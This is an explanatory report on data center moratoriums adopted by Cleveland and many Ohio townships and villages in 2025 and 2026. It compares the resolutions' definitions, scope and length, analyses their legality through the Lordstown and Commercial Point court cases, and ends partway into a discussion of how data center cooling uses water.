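The full council voted 14 to 1 on July 15 to approve the pause, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland to keep Flock cameras pause data center projects*. The pause exempts in-house server rooms, such as those at the Cleveland Clinic hospital system, Kazy explained in Axios' *Cleveland pumps the brakes on data centers*. Server farms inside multi-tenant buildings and corporate campuses are also exempt. The pause covers new standalone data centers and expansions of existing ones, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves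 Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). The exemption depends on a building's main use, not its size, so the pause applies to small standalone projects too.

Kazy's 90 days was too short. The council had hoped to take up new rules in mid-September, before the pause was due to end on October 16. On October 12, a council member said the city needed another 90 days to write the regulations (Castele, 2026, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers*). Two days later, the council was preparing to extend the moratorium into early 2027 (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027*). The July legislation allows an extension of up to three months, until about mid-January. Even with the extension, the pause would be only about half as long as the one Slife proposed.

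### Which places were responding to a project?

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Known project |
|---|---|---|
| Wellington | One-year moratorium, March | None in the village; the megasite was nearby |
| New Russia Township | Vote against rezoning, by March | County megasite with no tenant |
| Painesville Township | 12-month moratorium, May | None in the township; Perry Village was nearby |
| North Ridgeville | 12-month moratorium, by June | None |
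| Cleveland | Three-month moratorium, July | $1.6 billion application |

Cleveland is the only place in the table where a developer is known to have applied to build a data center, and even there the moratorium was proposed first. Wellington and North Ridgeville acted in advance, and Painesville Township probably did too, since the known project was in another community.

The Singapore company Bitdeer has a contract to buy about 257 acres in Shalersville Township, in the same county as Ravenna, and plans 15 buildings there, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Data center project team hosts Portage Co neighbors*. Ravenna's moratorium does not apply in Shalersville, and there is no clear evidence that the project prompted the city's vote.

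The places without a proposed project chose the longest pauses. A community loses little from a year-long freeze if nobody is trying to build there. In Cleveland, where a developer had proposed a $1.6 billion investment and construction unions filled the hearing room, the council had more to lose from a long delay.

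## What do the resolutions forbid, and for how long?

The townships' moratoriums differ in whether they count a bitcoin mine as a data center and whether they block applications filed before the vote. They last from 90 days to two years.

### What counts as a data center

Jerome Township's moratorium covers "NAICS 518", the industry code for data processing, hosting and related services, according to township minutes transcribed in *Jerome Township "Data Center" Pipeline* (Phillips, 2026). Vermilion and Florence townships and the city of Norton used the same code.

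The industry classification system sorts workplaces by their main activity. A hospital's main activity is health care, so its server room should fall outside the moratorium. Coverage is less clear for a bitcoin mine, a building full of computers that earn cryptocurrency by processing transactions. The moratorium's wording mentions data processing but not cryptocurrency, so whether it applies depends on how the system classifies mining.

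Montgomery Township, in Ashland County, limited its June 2026 moratorium to data centers with a demand of more than 25 MW (*A Resolution Establishing a Temporary Moratorium on the Construction of Data Centers*, 2026). The proposed state constitutional amendment would ban construction above the same threshold (Ohio State University, 2026), and the township probably borrowed the amendment's wording, since the two texts are so similar.

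The definition counts all the buildings on adjoining parcels together, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a 100 MW campus into five 20 MW buildings. It also counts power from any source, including on-site generators. But it wouldn't cover a 24 MW data center or most small bitcoin mines. *Ohio Moratoria* mentions a 500-server bitcoin operation at a former General Electric plant in Ravenna. If each machine drew 3.5 kilowatts, which is typical of recent mining hardware, the operation would need less than 2 MW.

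In southeastern Ohio, Athens Township's *A Resolution Declaring a Temporary Moratorium on the Receipt of Applications* (2026) covers any facility "primarily used to house" computer systems, servers or similar equipment that needs substantial power and mechanical cooling. A bitcoin mine fits that description. A server room inside a hospital probably doesn't, because the hospital is primarily for treating patients, but a separate server building on the hospital's grounds might. The township gives no number for "substantial", so its zoning official would have to decide whether smaller facilities qualify.

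The city of Dayton's proposed zoning definition could cover a hospital's server room, because it includes a "room" that primarily houses computing infrastructure. The village of Lordstown exempts small server rooms and its own data center, according to Development Docket.

Pierce Township's *A Resolution Initiating a Zoning Moratorium for Data Center Uses* (2026) freezes "data center uses" without defining them, even though it cites the lack of a definition in the township's zoning as one reason for the moratorium. This gives the township flexibility, but it also lets a developer argue that a particular project is not a data center use.

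Washington Township, near Dublin, tried to limit its moratorium to large data centers but defined them by reliability instead of size. The original motion, in Washington Township's *Minutes of December 9, 2025* (2025), applied to all data centers. In February, after the fiscal officer commented on the scope, the trustees limited the moratorium to "large scale" data centers, which they defined as Tiers 2 to 4, according to Washington Township's *Minutes of February 10, 2026* (2026). The fire chief, John Donahue, had explained to the trustees in December that the tiers measure reliability. A small data center with good backup systems could be in Tier 3 and be covered, while an enormous bitcoin mine with no backup could be in Tier 1 and be exempt.

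### Which applications stop

| Township | What the moratorium stops | Exemption for earlier applications |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome | Receiving, processing, issuing or approving zoning certificates | None in the motion |
| Washington | Construction or approval of data centers | None |
| Pierce | Accepting, processing or issuing zoning permits, site plan approvals and other development approvals | None |
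| Howland | Accepting, reviewing or approving zoning certificates, conditional uses, variances, rezonings and other approvals | Yes |
| Montgomery | Construction of data centers above 25 MW | None |
| Athens | Accepting, processing or approving zoning certificates, conditional uses, variances and other zoning approvals | None |

Jerome's freeze is narrower than Howland's because it leaves out rezonings. On the night the trustees adopted it, they were also due to resume a rezoning hearing for land where neighbors feared a data center. Rezoning alone would not let anyone build, but a landowner could get land rezoned during the freeze and apply for a certificate afterward.

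Athens Township's freeze may have a similar gap. It covers "any other zoning approvals", but the order is addressed to the zoning official, and township trustees decide rezonings. The freeze also applies only to the zoned part of the township. The Athens Independent reported that a New York developer had talked to local officials about 300 acres across the highway from Athens High School. Some of that land is in Dover Township, where the moratorium has no effect.

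Montgomery's trustees chose to ban construction rather than freeze applications. They wrote the ban as an amendment to the zoning resolution, so it still had to go through the zoning commission and a second vote by the trustees. They approved the text in mid-June and planned to sign it on July 1, Ashland Source reported. If each later step took the full time state law allows, the ban would not take effect until late November. The text does not require the zoning inspector to refuse applications before then.

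The texts also differ on applications already under review. Howland's moratorium applies only to applications submitted after it took effect, and Dayton exempts projects with a pending application. Development Docket calls this exemption standard in Ohio, but the Pierce and Athens resolutions don't include it. Both tell staff not to process or issue approvals, which on a plain reading stops pending applications too. Jerome's wording would do the same, yet the township approved data center permits after adopting it. Whether a township can lawfully stop a pending application depends on when the developer's rights vest.

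If a moratorium exempts applications already filed, a developer who hears about a coming vote can quickly file a placeholder application to qualify. Development Docket suggests exempting only complete applications, which would still protect developers who had done the work of preparing one.

None of these moratoriums closes a data center that is already operating, but some restrict expansion. Montgomery's definition of construction includes "modifications", so it would probably cover an addition to an existing data center above 25 MW. Athens bars the "expansion, or substantial modification of any new data center", and the word "new" makes it unclear whether an existing one could expand. The city of Vermilion's moratorium prevents existing businesses from expanding into data center use.

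A few townships added other kinds of development:

- Shawnee Township, near Lima, included battery storage and solar fields, according to WLIO's *Shawnee Township approves 18-month moratorium on data centers, energy projects* (2026).
- Swancreek Township, in Fulton County west of Toledo, included solar fields.
- Monroe Township, in Adams County, included small modular nuclear reactors, according to Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, OH Unanimously Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Some companies hope to use these reactors to power data centers.

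Davis (2026) reported in *Trustees Approve Six-Month Moratorium On Data Centers, Solar Fields* that Justin Watson, chairman of Swancreek's zoning commission, worried about who would clear the land if a data center or solar field closed. But the wider moratoriums also affect landowners who want to lease a field for solar panels and have no interest in data centers.

### How townships chose a length

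Moratoriums adopted in the spring usually lasted twelve months. Painesville Township chose that length, as did 13 of the 19 townships listed earlier, which voted between September 2025 and May 2026. Jackson Township (2026), near Columbus, also adopted a one-year freeze in May and told residents it was "not an outright rejection of development". Six-month moratoriums were also common. Lake Township, in Stark County, adopted one in April, according to Your Ohio News' *Lake Township sets moratorium on new data centers*. Warren Township did the same in November, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Warren Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026).

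Washington Township's first moratorium was the shortest, at 90 days, which gave its lawyer time to study what the township could do. The trustees then extended it to September 5, 2026, for a total of 270 days. Development Docket's figure of 360 days is wrong for this township. The freeze may have had little practical effect, because most of the land is zoned residential, which already rules out data centers, and the township can't provide water and sewer service for a large one. Trustee Charles Kranstuber still wanted to state the policy clearly.

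Several boards debated whether their moratorium should last six months or a year. In Scioto Township, south of Columbus, a trustee named Wolfe proposed six months, arguing that this was enough time to update the zoning code and that the trustees could extend a shorter pause. Wolfe also questioned whether a full year was legal. Other trustees doubted that they could write legally airtight rules in six months, and the board kept the full year, the Scioto Post reported.

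In Jerome Township, Wezlynn Davis wanted a twelve-month moratorium and Joe Craft was comfortable with six months. The third trustee, Barry Adler, reminded them how long zoning amendments take, and Davis then proposed nine months.

Swancreek's trustees didn't want a moratorium at first. In April, Rick Kazmierczak argued that a moratorium wouldn't change anything, because the trustees would still have to research data centers and decide on any projects (Davis, 2026, *Township Declines Moratorium On Data Centers*). A month later, Watson asked for a year to write new rules. Renee Walker thought it would be easier to approve the year and lift the freeze early, but Kazmierczak would accept only six months, and the board agreed to a freeze from May 5 to November 5.

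That schedule was tight because the legal steps for a zoning amendment can take 150 days. If they took that long, the zoning commission would have had to propose its rules by June 8, less than three weeks after its next meeting on May 19.

Drafters usually justify a moratorium's length by the work the township has to do. Pierce's trustees declared that eight months would be enough to evaluate standards and amend the zoning, and that they wanted to limit the moratorium's duration. In Washington Township, the lawyer, Rebecca Princehorn, considered the 90-day freeze lawful but recommended a formal resolution in case anyone challenged it, according to the township's *Minutes of January 13, 2026* (2026).

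A township can adopt a long moratorium and study nothing, so a moratorium's length is doubtful evidence that the township intends to study the issue. Development Docket argues that longer moratoriums are easier to defend because they do show this intent.

Montgomery Township's two-year moratorium is especially hard to justify as time to draft zoning rules. A zoning update that would limit data centers to industrial and highway commercial districts was already written, with a public hearing due on August 5. Trustee John Keim, who drafted the moratorium with help from a county prosecutor, had first proposed a permanent ban and still preferred one. He said the two years would give residents "peace of mind".

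Shawnee may have chosen 18 months because it has to write rules for three kinds of development. But Monroe gave itself 12 months for two kinds, and Swancreek gave itself only six months.

### Extensions, early endings and appeals

Howland's trustees gave themselves the most freedom to extend their moratorium. After a six-month renewal, they can add a "reasonable period" with no fixed limit. The city of Avon allows only one extension of up to six months. Pierce's resolution has no extension clause, but WVXU reports that the trustees have extended the moratorium twice, for a total of almost 16 months.

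Some moratoriums can also end early. Athens Township's ends if the trustees repeal it, if they adopt zoning rules for data centers, or if a lawful state or county order replaces it. The city of Tiffin's ends when its zoning review is complete. Franklin Township set no end date. Its trustees approved a freeze until they vote on changes to the zoning resolution, according to the League of Women Voters' *Franklin Township Trustees* (2026). The freeze therefore lasts as long as the zoning work does, even if the vote is late.

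The city of Tallmadge, near Akron, lets an applicant appeal on grounds of hardship. The Pierce, Athens and Montgomery resolutions have no such procedure, so a landowner who stands to lose a sale would have to persuade the trustees to change the moratorium, or go to court.

Most of the townships also ordered a study. Athens told its zoning commission to hold public meetings and gave it a list of 12 topics, including noise, water use, backup generators and what happens to a data center after it closes. Pierce told its staff to begin at once and to consider a prohibition. Weathersfield Township's moratorium also requires a review, Coupland reported. Under Montgomery's, the township "may" study data centers but does not have to. Neither Athens nor Pierce set a deadline for a draft, so the main pressure to finish is the expiration date, which the trustees can change.

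### A 100 MW application in Howland Township

If a developer applies for a zoning certificate for a 100 MW data center in Howland Township the day after the June 2026 vote, and the moratorium is already in effect, the township can't accept the application. The zoning district doesn't matter, and neither does the data center's size, because the moratorium described by the Tribune Chronicle has no power threshold. An application filed the day before the vote would have been exempt.

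The moratorium also covers requests for conditional use permits, variances and rezonings. The only uncertainty is whether it applies to land in a joint economic development district that Howland shares with its neighbors. The district's board has generally adopted the township's zoning, but it is a separate entity. The planning director, Kim Mascarella, said officials would look into the question.

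The developer then waits for the zoning commission to write definitions and standards for matters such as electricity demand and generator noise. The commission meets on the third Wednesday of each month, according to Howland Township's *Zoning Commission*, so it has five regular meetings from July through November. If the legal steps took their full 150 days, the commission would need a formal proposal about a month after the vote to finish within 180 days.

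In November, about a month before the moratorium was due to end, Howland's trustees extended it to give the commission more time for research, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Howland extends data center moratorium* (2026). A full six-month renewal would keep the developer waiting until about June 2027, and the trustees could then extend it again.

When the freeze ends, the developer has no application on file because the township never accepted one, so it has to apply again under whatever rules are then in force.

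## Can an Ohio township lawfully stop data centers for a time?

An Ohio township can probably impose a short pause while it writes new zoning rules, but the law is unsettled. The state statutes that let townships zone land do not mention moratoriums, and no Ohio court is known to have ruled on a township's data center moratorium. In the closest case, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in October 2026 that Lordstown, a village in Trumbull County, did not have to review a data center plan that a developer had submitted before the village's moratorium began.

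### Where the power to zone comes from

| Government | Source of power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City or village | Article XVIII of the Ohio Constitution | Local regulations cannot conflict with the state's general laws |
| Township | Chapter 519 of the Ohio Revised Code | Trustees have only the powers in the statutes |
| Limited home rule township | Chapters 504 and 519 | Resolutions cannot conflict with general laws |
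| County | Chapter 303 | Commissioners have only the powers in the statutes |

Chapter 519 lets trustees regulate where buildings go, how large they are and how owners use the land, as long as the rules follow a comprehensive plan. Those rules can be strict. In *Apple Group v. Granger Township*, which is on an Ohio State University list of zoning cases, a developer wanted to build housing on less land than the township required. The court found that the township's zoning complied with chapter 519 and was constitutional as applied to the project.

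Larger townships can adopt a limited home rule government under chapter 504, which lets their trustees pass local regulations without a specific statute authorizing each one. But chapter 519 is part of the state's general law, so trustees with limited home rule may still have to follow its steps for changing zoning.

Development Docket (2026) cites all three chapters in its survey of Ohio moratoriums. None of the chapters expressly allows a local government to stop taking zoning applications.

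### Does the power to zone include the power to pause?

In *Yorkavitz v. Board of Township Trustees* (1957), the Ohio Supreme Court held that townships have only the zoning power that the legislature expressly delegates to them. A developer challenging a moratorium could cite this ruling to argue that the power to regulate land use does not include the power to refuse applications.

State law explicitly lets county commissioners prohibit large wind and solar projects, and in 2025 Richland County's commissioners did so in 11 of the county's 18 townships. Commissioner Tony Vero said they had no such authority over data centers, according to Richland Source's *Richland County commissioners oppose data center plan but cannot ban them* (2026). His statement supports the developers' reading, although he was discussing a ban and not a temporary halt.

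A similar argument worked quickly in Texas, where counties generally cannot zone. After Hill County adopted a moratorium, a developer sued for $100 million in federal court, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium after two weeks, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. An Ohio township with zoning is in a stronger position because it already has authority over the land use it is pausing.

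Defenders of the moratoriums can argue that the power to write zoning rules implies a power to keep things as they are while writing them. Otherwise a developer who read about a proposed rule could defeat its purpose by filing an application during the five months that an amendment can take. This argument is strongest for a six-month pause with a draft under way, and much weaker for a long freeze with no drafting.

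Procedure is a harder problem, because most trustees adopted their moratorium with a single vote, without the hearings that a zoning amendment requires, and left the zoning resolution unchanged. If that resolution still lists data centers as a permitted use, a developer can argue that the inspector must issue a certificate for plans that comply. The trustees' best reply is that a pause only postpones a decision and doesn't change any rule. Montgomery Township's slower route, a zoning amendment, avoids this objection.

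The law firm Vorys warned in April 2026 that opponents could challenge a moratorium over the government's authority, the procedure it followed, vested rights and constitutional limits. Lawyers for local governments have been cautious too. Lordstown's solicitor, Matt Ries, persuaded the village council to repeal a ban on data centers and consider a 180-day moratorium instead. He told residents, "I know this will be unpopular," according to Coupland's *Lordstown repeals data center ban* (2025). The village of Archbold tabled its moratorium in February but later adopted one for six months, according to The Village Reporter's *Council Approves Six-Month Data Center Moratorium Despite Legal Hesitation* (2026).

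### Townships with no zoning

Leah Curtis, general counsel for the Ohio Farm Bureau, said places without local zoning most likely have "no limitation for locating a data center or really anything else." Construction noise and road use are also harder to regulate there, according to WOUB's *In Ohio’s rural areas, zoning is sometimes a four letter word*.

This gap is large in southeast Ohio, where ten counties have at least one data center proposal and most proposed sites are in places without zoning. Emily Harper, who lives in Adams County, thought developers were taking advantage of the area because it was "unzoned" and "rural Appalachian".

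Adopting zoning is possible but unpopular. When residents of Scioto Township, in Jackson County, discussed zoning in March, the trustees warned of "spiraling" regulations, such as rules about when to mow a lawn. Curtis replied that zoning need not be so detailed, since each community decides what to regulate. Kyle Brooks of the Ohio Township Association said a comprehensive plan can be slow and expensive, and typically requires a zoning lawyer or consultant. Two townships in Adams County have started the process anyway, as has Hamilton Township in Lawrence County, where a data center project surprised local officials.

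Nondisclosure agreements can leave a township with too little time to adopt zoning. Chapter 519 protects land uses that were lawful when zoning took effect, so a data center already in operation could stay. The Washington County commissioners signed nondisclosure agreements with a developer, and officials or landowners have signed similar agreements in Adams, Scioto, Pike and Brown counties. In Brown County, one agreement kept officials from acknowledging for months that a project was a data center. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the agreements protect companies from competitors.

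Unzoned townships have a few other powers, such as requiring permits to dig under township roads, but a court can stop trustees from misusing them. In a case over a fiber-optic upgrade, Ohio's Seventh District Court of Appeals (2025) granted Armstrong Utilities the writ it had requested against Poland Township. The company had submitted technical plans and applied for an excavation permit at the township's request.

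### On-site power plants

Townships cannot use zoning to control a public utility's buildings, with a few exceptions such as some cell towers. A data center probably does not qualify for this exemption. Courts look at whether a business serves the general public, and a data center built for one cloud company does not. A gas plant that supplies only that data center would also have trouble qualifying.

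Large power plants can avoid township zoning in a different way. Any plant of 50 MW or more needs a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state agency. Once a plant has that certificate, no local government can require a separate permit to build it. EdgeConneX plans to seek the board's approval for a gas plant at its data center in Ashville, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026).

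The state certificate covers the power plant but not the data center buildings, which remain subject to local zoning. A township could therefore lose control of the generators but still refuse a zoning certificate for the data center. The moratoriums in Shawnee and Swancreek townships also cover solar fields, but they can stop only a small solar project, not one of 50 MW or more that the state has approved.

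### How annexation removes land from a township's control

Residents of Monclova Township feared that the city of Maumee would annex a possible data center site, but a township cannot veto an annexation. Ohio has an expedited procedure for sites of up to 500 acres when every landowner signs the petition, and the Monclova site is 200 acres. The county commissioners must approve the petition if it meets a list of conditions in state law, such as how much of the site's boundary touches the city. The township can object only on the ground that the petition fails to meet those conditions.

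Township zoning stays in force on annexed land until the city or village replaces it. Most of the moratoriums are separate from the zoning resolution, so it is unclear whether they would also stay in force. Since Maumee rescinded its own moratorium, the Monclova site's protection has depended mostly on whether Maumee wants the land and what its new zoning requires.

Jackson Township, near Columbus, has the same problem because its trustees could apply their May 2026 moratorium only to unincorporated land. Residents then petitioned neighboring Grove City to reject an annexation tied to a potential data center on Rensch Road. The campus could cover more than 300 acres, according to the petition described in Hoodline's *Jackson Township slams brakes on data center plans near Grove City* (2026).

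On April 21, Mansfield Mayor Jodie Perry said the city would not go ahead with a data center project that could have involved annexing part of Franklin Township, in Richland County.

### The Lordstown case

Bristolville 25 Developer wanted to build four three-story data centers for $3.6 billion on industrial land in the village of Lordstown. The 133-acre site extends into Jackson Township (not the one near Columbus). The company had promised 120 permanent jobs, 1,600 construction jobs and $10.8 million for the village's water system, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *AI developers lawsuit to move ahead* (2025).

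The dispute took exactly a year from the first filing to the ruling:

- **October 20, 2025:** Bristolville submitted a draft site plan. Data centers were still a permitted use on the land.
- **October 21:** Kellie Bordner, the village's planning and zoning administrator, replied that her office could not proceed until the council voted on a proposed ban.
- **November 3:** The council banned new data centers by a vote of 6-0. The ban was due to take effect on December 3, according to The Business Journal's *Developers petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown data center project*.
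- **November:** Bristolville and the property company BHGH asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, a court order that would make the village review the plan. On November 17 the court gave the village four days to respond, as recorded in the Ohio Supreme Court's *Case Announcements* (2025).
- **December 1:** The council repealed the ban, two days before it was due to take effect.
- **December 24:** The court refused to dismiss the case.
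- **January 5, 2026:** The council adopted a 180-day moratorium. In June it extended the moratorium through the end of the year.
- **October 20, 2026:** The court ruled unanimously for the village.

The site plan arrived two weeks before the vote on the ban and 11 weeks before the moratorium, though news reports often describe it as arriving days before the moratorium. For five of those 11 weeks, from December 1 to January 5, Lordstown had neither a ban nor a moratorium.

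The village denied that it was refusing to review the plan. It argued that the submission was incomplete and officials were waiting for documents, according to WFMJ's *Lordstown*. In its formal answer, the village acknowledged that the zoning office had been closed because of illness on October 20 and 21, WFMJ reported in *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court*. Bordner had sent the draft to the village engineer after the vote on the ban, but the village suspended the review when it adopted the moratorium. At the January hearing on the moratorium, Bristolville's lawyer, Cary Snyder, argued that the project should be exempt because the company had been asking for a review since October, the Tribune Chronicle (2026) reported.

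### Why Bristolville lost

Bristolville argued that it had a vested right to a decision under the rules in force when it submitted its plan. It relied on two older Ohio Supreme Court cases, which Court News Ohio describes in its summary of the ruling, *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026).

The first was *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), about a building permit for an apartment complex. The court held that an owner secures the right to a permit when filing the application. A city therefore can't defeat a valid application by changing its zoning afterward.

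The other was *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold* (1941). A property owner's permit for a commercial building expired before construction began, and the city council then passed an emergency ordinance that would have prohibited the building. The court ordered the city to grant a second permit, because the council had not followed its own process for changing the zoning and the owner would have qualified without the ordinance.

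The justices ruled that Bristolville had misapplied both cases. Lordstown requires developers to go through a four-step site plan review before they can apply for a zoning permit:

1. The developer shares its plans with the village engineer and other officials.
2. The two sides agree to more detailed planning for matters such as utilities, stormwater and safety.
3. The engineer and the zoning administrator comment in writing on any deficiencies.
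4. The planning and zoning commission votes on the final site plan.

The developer can file for a permit only after that. Bristolville had submitted a draft for the first step, so the right in *Gibson* had not yet vested. The owner in *Fairmount Center* was even further along and had already held a permit.

Because Bristolville had no vested right, the village could enforce the moratorium against the company's submission and had no duty to continue the review. The Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan* (2026) attributes the result to the earlier ban, but the court's own news service cites the unfinished application.

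As a result, a developer's protection depends a lot on how a local government organizes its permit process. A village with a long preliminary review has more time to adopt a moratorium than one that accepts a permit application on the first day. A developer can also spend heavily on land and engineering before gaining any protection.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court indicated that Lordstown might have had a duty to act if Bristolville had finished the steps required to apply for a permit, but it did not decide whether a moratorium can stop a complete application. The precedent is therefore narrower than Mayor Jackie Woodward suggested. She called the decision a victory for "all the municipalities in Ohio" and a precedent for other communities, according to The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026).

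The ruling also does not settle how long a moratorium can last. Because Bristolville asked the court to order a review rather than award compensation, the case did not test whether a moratorium can be a taking of private property.

For townships, the largest gap is authority. Lordstown could rely on home rule, so its case doesn't establish that chapter 519 lets trustees adopt a moratorium. A lower court could still borrow the reasoning about vested rights, since *Gibson* depends on when an owner applies for a permit. If it did, the result would vary with the township's zoning:

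- Where a data center is a permitted use and the township has no preliminary review, the developer's first filing may be the application for a zoning certificate. Under *Gibson*, the right could vest that day.
- Where the township requires a site plan review first, a developer still in that review would be in much the same position as Bristolville.
- Where a data center is a conditional use, filing might secure the old rules but not an approval, because the board of zoning appeals still has to decide.

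*Fairmount Center* could be a greater legal risk for townships than it was for Lordstown. Trustees who adopt a moratorium without following the zoning amendment procedure are open to the same criticism as the city council in that case.

An earlier case also shows that courts can order a preliminary review. In 1993, Kmart asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make Westlake, a Cleveland suburb, consider the company's development plan. The city wanted the case dismissed because new ordinances had since taken effect, according to the legal archive Hall Approved. In *State ex rel. Kmart Corp. v. City of Westlake Planning Commission* (1994), the court held that a city official had a duty to review the plan. A developer whose township keeps delaying without a moratorium could cite that decision.

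### The suit against Commercial Point

A suit against Commercial Point, a village south of Columbus, centers on the question the Lordstown ruling left open. The developer K-Nova II claims it had already filed a complete application when the village adopted an 18-month moratorium.

Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court* reports the company's account, taken from its petition. The village annexed K-Nova's land in December 2023 and by May 2024 had zoned it only for data centers. K-Nova submitted its site plan on April 1, 2026, and paid a $534,121.85 fee. The village's zoning administrator certified the application as complete the next day, which gave the council until June 2 to vote on it. On April 29 the village sent a letter listing problems with the plans, which K-Nova calls "contrived deficiencies", and the company replied the next day. The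 council passed the moratorium as an emergency ordinance on May 4.

The village then offered to refund the fee, but K-Nova refused and argued that a refund would not release the village from its duty to review an application.

| | Lordstown | Commercial Point |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer submitted | Draft site plan, the first of four steps | Site plan application with a fee |
| The village's first response | Review could not begin until the vote on a ban | Certified the application as complete |
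| Time from filing to moratorium | 77 days, though the ban came after 14 | 33 days |
| Outcome | The village won | No reported decision |

K-Nova has a stronger case than Bristolville, but it could still lose. The company argues that rights vest on the day a developer starts a formal permit application, but after the Lordstown ruling, starting one is not enough. The justices would have to decide whether K-Nova's certified site plan is equivalent to the permit application in *Gibson* or just another preliminary step.

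The entries from mid-August to late October in the Ohio Supreme Court's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) mention no decision in K-Nova's case. Some of those entries announce rulings without naming the cases, so they do not prove that the suit was still pending.

### How a developer could challenge a township

Lordstown and Commercial Point are villages. There is no known suit against an Ohio township over a data center moratorium, but other zoning disputes show how such a suit might proceed.

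A developer usually cannot go straight to court. In 2025 a state appeals court ruled against Woodstock Solar, which had sued over a Rush Township zoning inspector's order to stop building a 40 MW solar project. The company should have appealed to the township's board of zoning appeals first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Solar Firm Erred When Disputing Stop-Work Order, Ohio Court Says* (2025).

The developer also needs an actual decision to appeal. In Hinckley Township, in Medina County, a zoning inspector told the owners of a closed tavern that they could no longer reopen it. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this opinion could not trigger an appeal, according to Court News Ohio's *Zoning Official’s Opposition to Reopening Tavern Could Not Trigger Appeal*. A moratorium that bars the inspector from accepting applications could make an ordinary appeal difficult, because the inspector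 might never issue a formal refusal. The developer could then argue that mandamus is the only available remedy.

A developer that wins a writ might still not get approval. In a case involving the quarry company Martin Marietta, a court ordered a city to act on a site plan within a reasonable time but refused to order the city to approve it, according to Midpage's *State ex rel. Martin Marietta*. A lawsuit might also outlast a six-month moratorium, since Bristolville waited about 11 months for its ruling. A suit makes more sense against an 18-month or two-year freeze, or when the developer expects the permanent rules to exclude data centers.

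### Takings and due process

The US and Ohio constitutions require the government to pay for private property it takes. A landowner could argue that a moratorium takes property temporarily by preventing its most profitable use.

The main obstacle to a landowner's takings claim is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts weigh the length of the delay, the economic harm and the owner's reasonable expectations, among other factors. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

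Most of the Ohio townships that passed moratoriums in the spring chose a year or less. Shawnee Township's 18-month moratorium and Montgomery Township's two-year one are more vulnerable to legal challenge, as are shorter moratoriums that trustees keep extending. A farmer who can't sell to a data center developer for a year can still grow crops, so the land keeps much of its value. K-Nova has a better argument about economic harm because its land is zoned only for data centers. The village could reply that the moratorium is temporary and that it can rezone the land.

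In Ohio, an owner who claims a taking seeks a writ of mandamus to make the government begin proceedings to pay for the property. AWMS Water Solutions did this after the state suspended operations at its saltwater-injection well. The Ohio Supreme Court twice reversed rulings against the company, according to Justia's *Real Estate & Property Law Opinion Summaries*, so courts may take a claim over a suspension seriously. But AWMS already had a well, whereas many data center developers have no permit and only a contract to buy land.

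The due process argument is that a moratorium is arbitrary or unfairly targets one owner. Courts usually uphold zoning that is reasonably related to public health, safety or welfare, and a township can point to concerns about noise, water and fire protection. Its case is stronger if the moratorium applies throughout the township and the zoning commission is working on new rules. An emergency vote soon after a developer files a complete application looks more like an attempt to stop one project.

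Owners who bought land before the rules changed may also cite *Boice v. Ottawa Hills*. An Ohio village had increased the minimum size of a buildable lot, and the court ruled that it could not use the change to prevent construction on a vacant lot that its owners had bought before the increase. But the new minimum had no end date, whereas a moratorium only delays construction, so the case would be more useful against permanent rules that leave an owner with no way to build.

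ECO TIP West has sued Chatham County, North Carolina, arguing that it invested more than $11 million in a planned 750 MW data center after a county zoning permit confirmed that the use was allowed, WilmerHale reports. North Carolina protects rights based on such spending by statute. In Ohio, under *Gibson*, the date of the permit application matters more than the amount spent, so a developer that has spent little but filed a complete application could have a better claim than one that has spent millions on a draft.

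## Are the fears about water and noise well founded?

The fear of noise is well founded for people who live close to a large data center, although researchers have made few careful measurements. Whether the fear of water shortages is well founded depends on how the data center cools its servers and on the size of the local water system. A 100 MW data center would hardly affect a utility as large as Columbus's, but on a hot day it could take all the spare capacity of a small town's system.

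### How cooling uses water

A cooling system moves heat from the servers to the outdoor air, usually in three stages, which *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) calls loops. The first carries heat out of the server racks in air or liquid. The second takes heat from the first, often with a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The third releases the heat outside.

If the outdoor loop has an evaporative cooling tower, most of the water use is in that loop. Warm water falls through the tower as a spray while fans draw air upward. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the operator has to keep replacing what evaporates.

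A dry cooler instead blows outdoor air across pipes, like a car radiator, and evaporates no water. It works only while the air is cooler than the liquid in the pipes. Masanet gives the example of AI servers that can be cooled with liquid at 45°C (113°F). A dry cooler could cool them in air up to about 40°C (104°F), a temperature Ohio rarely reaches. Servers that need colder liquid also need a chiller or evaporation in warm weather.

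NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, says that the newest AI data centers frequently combine dry coolers with "closed-loop" liquid cooling and consume no water in operation. This combination does need no water for cooling after the pipes are first filled. But "closed-loop" may describe only the liquid that circulates past the servers, while the outdoor loop still evaporates water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center under construction that has a closed-loop system but has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day, mostly for evaporative cooling in extreme heat. When a developer uses the term, a township can ask how the heat leaves the building to find out whether the system evaporates water.

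Saving water also increases electricity use. Company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected show water-cooled data centers using 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. NetChoice's figure is 20% on the hottest days. A township that requires dry cooling would protect its water system but add to the demand for power when the grid is under the most strain.

### The arithmetic for a 100 MW data center

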